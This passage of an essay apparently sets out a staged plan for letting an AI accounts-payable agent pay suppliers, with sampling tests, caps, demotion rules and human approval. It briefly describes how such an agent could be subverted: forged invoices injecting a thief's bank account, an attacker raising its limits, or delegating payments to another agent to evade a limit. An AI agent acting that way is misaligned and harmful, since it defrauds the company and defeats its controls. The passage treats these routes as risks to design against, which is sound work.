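Sampling lets through most of the errors that the clerks would have stopped. Suppose they find errors in 0.3% of the payments they review, whatever the size. This table compares a 10% sample with full review:

| Group | Staff time saved a month | Extra loss a month |
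|---|---|---|
| Small | $18,900 | $1,890 |
| Medium | $6,750 | $4,050 |
| Large | $1,350 | $6,750 |

Sampling is clearly worthwhile for small payments and moderately worthwhile for medium ones, but it loses money on large ones. The plan therefore ends with the agent making payments of up to $5,000 on its own, while people still approve anything larger.

### The three stages

At every stage, ordinary software compares the order, receipt and invoice, looks for duplicates, and blocks payments to any bank account that a person hasn't confirmed. A clerk also reviews the first three invoices the agent handles from each supplier.

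| | Stage 1: approve everything | Stage 2: sample small payments | Stage 3: standing authority up to $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent may do | Propose payments | Also pay confirmed suppliers up to $500 | Also pay them up to $5,000 |
| Who approves | Clerks approve every payment, and the treasurer also approves large ones | Clerks approve 10% of small payments and all medium ones. Large ones as before | Clerks approve 10% of small and medium payments. Large ones as before |
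| Evidence to enter | Correct results on stored invoices, including forged ones | One month of reviewed small payments that pass the test below | Two months of reviewed medium payments that pass it |
| Cap on unreviewed payments | None go out | $75,000 a day | A further $200,000 a day for medium payments |
| What sends it back | Errors in more than 2% of proposals, after which the company stops using the agent and fixes it | Seven errors in a month's sample of small payments, or one serious error | Four errors in a month's sample of medium payments, or one serious error |
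| Review time a month | 500 hours | 185 hours | 73 hours |

The clerks would normally find about two errors a month in the small sample and one in the medium sample. If the agent hadn't got worse, either limit would send a group back by chance in less than 1% of months.

A serious error is a payment to an unconfirmed account, a payment above a limit, or the same mistake with two suppliers. The payment system should block the first two, so if either happens, the controls have failed and every group returns to stage 1. After a repeated mistake, only the group where it occurred goes back, unless the cause affects the others too.

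To carry out a demotion, the payment system holds every waiting payment in the group. The demotion also has to reach every other system the agent can pay through. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes software that blocks an agent's actions if it hasn't recently been able to check whether someone has withdrawn the agent's permissions.

The daily caps are a little above normal spending. If small payments average $200 and medium ones $1,500, the agent would normally send about $60,000 and $160,000 per working day without review. Losing $200,000 in a day would still hurt the company, so it also caps payments to each supplier at what it owes for goods and services that staff have recorded as received. Paying a $3,000 invoice twice would exceed this cap unless the company owed that supplier at least another $3,000.

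Payments made at the same moment can together exceed a cap. If $5,000 of the cap is left and two payments of $4,000 arrive at once, each looks acceptable alone. Blackburn and colleagues prevent this by reserving part of the cap for each payment before authorising it, so the second payment would fail.

### The test for promotion

The company promotes a group when reviewing every payment costs more than it saves. Each review costs $3. To estimate what a review saves, the company multiplies the average loss per error by the share of payments in which clerks find errors, using the 95% upper bound on that share to allow for luck in the results so far.

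Suppose the clerks find 21 errors in the first 7,000 small payments. The upper bound on the error rate is 30.2/7,000, or 0.43%. Each review therefore prevents at most about $0.43 of loss, so the small payments pass easily.

One month is too short for medium payments. Seven errors in 2,500 payments give an upper bound on the error rate of 13.15/2,500, or 0.53%, so each review could be preventing up to $3.16 of loss. The company therefore decides in advance to judge medium payments after two months. If the clerks find 15 errors in 5,000 payments, the bound is 23.1/5,000, or 0.46%, and each review prevents at most $2.77 of loss. The medium payments then pass, even though the error rate is slightly higher than in the first month, because twice as much evidence brings the bound closer to the observed rate.

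Large payments would pass only after 5,000 in a row with no errors found, which would take ten months.

A low error count can also mean that the clerks aren't checking the payments. If they caught nothing, their reviews would be worth nothing and every group would pass, but the company wouldn't know how much it was losing. It therefore also plants 50 wrong payments and promotes no group unless the clerks find at least 30 of them. It then waits a month to reconcile suppliers' statements. In total, small payments can move to sampling after two months, and medium ones after three.

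Each group has to qualify on its own record, because a $4,000 invoice may involve part-deliveries, deposits and credits that a $200 one doesn't. The company also adds up a supplier's invoices for the same order, so that nobody can split a large payment into two medium ones.

### New payees, changed accounts and urgent requests

Suppose 100 payments a month go to a new payee or a changed bank account. For each, a clerk phones the supplier on a number that didn't come from the invoice. At ten minutes a call, this adds about 17 hours of clerk time a month at every stage of the plan.

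These calls should continue longest because the company can't gather enough evidence to drop them. If a fraud would cost the company $20,000 and a call costs $10, the promotion test would require 6,000 such payments in a row with no fraud found. That would take five years, and fraudsters would have changed their methods by then. The agent's record with established suppliers doesn't help, because it doesn't show who owns a new account. The company learns that from the call, and the agent can't learn it by reading the invoice more carefully.

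Fraudsters often claim that a payment is urgent so that nobody has time to call. The payment system therefore sends a clerk any request to pay before the agreed date or outside the normal payment run. The clerk can agree to pay early, but can't skip the call if the account is new.

An urgent request is less dangerous when the company has already confirmed the account. Paying a genuine $4,000 invoice twenty days early costs about $18 in interest at 8%. If the company later wants to relax one of these checks, it should start with urgent requests from established suppliers.

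### What the agent must not control

An agent that could add a payee and pay it would both set up and release the same payment, which separation of duties forbids. A forged invoice could also lead it to add a thief's account to the list of confirmed payees. If the agent could raise its own limits, an attacker who took control of it could raise them too.

Some card products already prevent this. Mercury, which provides business banking, requires a person to create the agent's card and doesn't let the agent raise the card's limit, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards*.

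People can also loosen limits too readily. COSO, a group of five accounting and auditing associations, publishes a widely used framework for internal control. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) lists "threshold creep leading to over-automation" among the risks of automated transactions. It recommends that the people who configure the AI shouldn't also review its output, and that several people approve any change to a threshold. In this company, the controller and the treasurer would both have to approve raising the $500 limit to $600, and clerks would then check a sample of the payments between $500 and $600.

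The company can also keep bank details away from the agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how the data-privacy company Terminal 3 does this for its payroll. The agent sees a reference number for each employee but no account number or salary. Before each monthly run, the human resources director signs an authorisation that caps the total at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything the authorisation doesn't cover.

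The agent would ask to pay supplier 4172, and the payment system would look up the account number in that supplier's record. A forged invoice with a new account number couldn't redirect the money unless a person changed the record.

An agent might also get round a limit by passing the payment to another agent. Racioppi's design lets an agent delegate only permissions at least as strict as its own, so a payment that needs a person's confirmation still needs it after being passed to a second agent.

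### Records to keep

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Every proposal, with its documents, the model version and the prompt | Finding the cause of an error, and testing later versions on the same invoice |
| Refusals by clerks or software, with reasons | Counting errors and good payments wrongly refused |
| Overrides, where a clerk changes a payment or approves one that the software flagged | Finding limits that don't fit the work, and clerks who ignore warnings |
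| Time spent on each review | Finding reviews too short to be real |
| Errors found later, and how they came to light | Estimating what the clerks miss |
| Amounts recovered | Updating the average loss |

IMDA suggests tracking how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond, since few overrides and fast responses may mean people are approving without checking. A clerk who approves 100 payments in 20 minutes has spent an average of 12 seconds on each and can't have compared many of them with an order. The override rate is harder to interpret, because it also falls when the agent improves. The planted errors help to distinguish careless approval from a better agent.

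Recovery records can change a decision even when the agent's error rate hasn't changed. If suppliers become slower to return overpayments and the average loss on a medium payment rises from $600 to $900, the upper bound on the loss a review prevents rises from $2.77 to $4.16. The company should then go back to reviewing all medium payments.

Neither staff nor the agent should be able to edit these records. Racioppi's software logs every permitted and refused action and links each entry to the one before, so a later change would be detectable.

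### Who decides on a promotion

Moving small payments to stage 2 saves $18,900 a month. An accounts payable manager whose bonus depends on the cost per invoice would find it hard to judge the evidence impartially, and would have a reason not to record errors that could reverse the saving. That manager can request the move but shouldn't decide whether to approve it.

The company's internal auditors count the errors and run the tests with planted payments. The controller, who is responsible for the accuracy of the accounts, decides whether to promote a group, and the treasurer has to agree to the cap. Neither can promote a group that fails the test. Any clerk can send a group back to full review without permission. A company with no internal auditors could hire an outside accountant to count the errors, preferably not from the firm that audits its accounts.

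COSO recommends that a committee from legal, compliance, IT, risk and operations approve important uses of AI, and that those in charge of oversight be able to order independent validation. Such a committee helps only if some of its members don't benefit from the savings.

### After a model or prompt change

Switching the agent to a new model makes much of its error record obsolete, but doesn't affect how well clerks catch errors or how much money suppliers return. The company restarts only the part of the record that the switch could affect.

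| Change | What restarts | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The agent's error record in every group | The clerks' catch rate, confirmed accounts and average losses |
| New prompt for one kind of invoice | The record for those invoices | The record for other invoices |
| Supplier changes its invoice format | Review of that supplier's next three invoices | The record for other suppliers |
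| Higher payment limit | Payments between the old and new limits begin in stage 1 | The record below the old limit |

IMDA suggests reviewing prompt refinements less strictly than model updates. That is risky for payments, because adding one sentence to a prompt, such as "ignore small differences in price", could change hundreds of them. The company should base the level of review on which payments a change could affect.

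When the model changes, the new version first processes stored invoices alongside the old one. COSO gives an example of a similar test for expense-monitoring software, with approval from both the person responsible for the control and the reviewers. If the new version does at least as well, clerks review its next 600 small and 600 medium payments, which takes 60 hours.

At the old error rate, the clerks would find about two errors in each group. If they find five or more in a group, the agent returns to stage 1. An unchanged agent would fail this check about 4% of the time. But the check would miss a tripled error rate more than a third of the time, so the clerks sample 20% of payments for the next month instead of 10%.

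Restarting the whole record instead would put medium payments back under full review for three months.

The company can't do any of this if the provider changes the model without telling it. The contract should require notice and let the company keep using the old version until it has finished testing the new one.

### How published schemes compare

IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, in which a person approves every action, approves significant steps, approves only critical ones, or observes and audits afterwards. Stage 3 combines the last two, since people approve payments above $5,000 and check a sample of the rest. IMDA isn't entirely consistent about payments. It lists them among the irreversible actions that may need approval, but its third level requires approval only above a set amount.

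IMDA also describes how the software company Dayos divides its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review them. An agent handles the safest 60% alone, with an audit every two weeks. It needs an engineer's approval for the next 30% and doesn't handle the remaining 10%. The shares resemble this company's 70%, 25% and 5%, but Dayos's agent acts alone only when the company can reverse the action, such as a password reset, whereas even a small payment may be impossible to recover.

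In one of COSO's examples, an agent posts accounting entries by itself when its confidence in a match exceeds a "validated threshold". COSO doesn't say what the threshold should be or how many cases would validate it. Ramp found that such confidence scores hardly vary, so a company should check that they separate good matches from bad ones.

COSO also distinguishes between relying on an AI's matches and having staff redo all or a sample of them. A company that relies on the matches for financial reporting needs as much evidence that the matching works as it would for any other control. This company's 10% sample might spare it from gathering some of that evidence, but it should ask its auditor first, because nobody checks the other 90%.

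Banking products offer simpler levels. Meow, which provides business accounts, lets a new agent read account data and request payments, according to its *Agent-Native vs. Agent-Compatible*. The account holder can instead choose read-only access or full autonomy within spending limits, according to Meow's setup instructions. Meow advises customers to test the limits, exceptions and logs before expanding what an agent does, but doesn't say what result is good enough. The card company Brex tells customers to set their AI assistant to ask for approval before acting, a setting that is weaker than a check in the payment system.

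Racioppi labels each permission "auto", "confirm" or "forbid" and can attach a limit on total payments. At this company, small payments to confirmed suppliers would be "auto", large ones "confirm", and adding a payee "forbid". The labels don't cover random sampling, so the company would have to add it. Racioppi's system is still being built and has no test results.

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) uses the similar labels "allow", "require escalation" and "deny". Each set of rules must also include at least one performance threshold that triggers an audit or escalation when the agent breaches it. The company could use its limit of four errors as that threshold, but Mavračić leaves the number to the user.

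| Scheme | Levels of authority | Numerical test for promotion |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Four levels of human involvement | None |
| COSO | Automatic posting above a threshold, human review below it | None, though the threshold must be "validated" |
| Meow | Read-only, request to spend, full autonomy within limits | None |
| Racioppi | Auto, confirm, forbid | None |
| Mavračić | Allow, require escalation, deny | None, but users can set a threshold for escalation |

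The right error rate depends on how much an error would cost, so no single rate would suit every company. But these schemes could give companies a method for working out their own. Without a method, two companies could follow the same guidance and one could promote an agent after ten error-free payments while the other waited for ten thousand.

### Pressure to keep promoting

Numbering the stages can make the last one look like the goal. Managers may then keep asking why large payments still need approval, or retest a group until it passes by chance.

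The company can reduce this pressure by deciding in advance how far each group of payments can advance. Large payments have no later stage, and each other group gets at most two attempts a year to move up. Standing authority expires after a year unless the controller renews it on new evidence. Mavračić handles exceptions to an agent's rules similarly, giving each a named approver, a justification and an end date. Renewal could become a formality, so internal audit should report to the board on every renewal and on any group that stayed promoted after failing a check.

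Doing without stages wouldn't remove the pressure. Overworked clerks would probably find shortcuts, as Claude Code's users did, and nobody would have tested those.

### Savings that arrive late

A finance director might object, conversely, that the company is paying for reviews it could already do without. Reviewing every small payment for two months costs $37,800 more than sampling from the first day, and reviewing every medium payment for three months costs $20,250 more.

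For medium payments, waiting to start sampling is worth the extra staff cost. If the agent got 5% of them wrong and clerks caught 60% of the errors they saw, sampling from the start would save $6,750 a month in staff time but add $40,500 in losses.

The complaint is much stronger for small payments. At the same 5% error rate, the extra losses would be $18,900 a month, equal to what sampling saves. The company could therefore start sampling small payments after a week of full review, or about 1,700 payments. Until the first suppliers' statements arrive, it should let the agent make only payments of $100 or less without approval.

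If the company has already used the agent for a year with per-payment approval and recorded the agent's errors, it can apply the test to those records and skip most of the wait. It would still need to plant errors to measure how many the clerks catch. A vendor's accuracy figure from other customers is no substitute for the company's own data, because those customers have different suppliers, invoices and reviewers.
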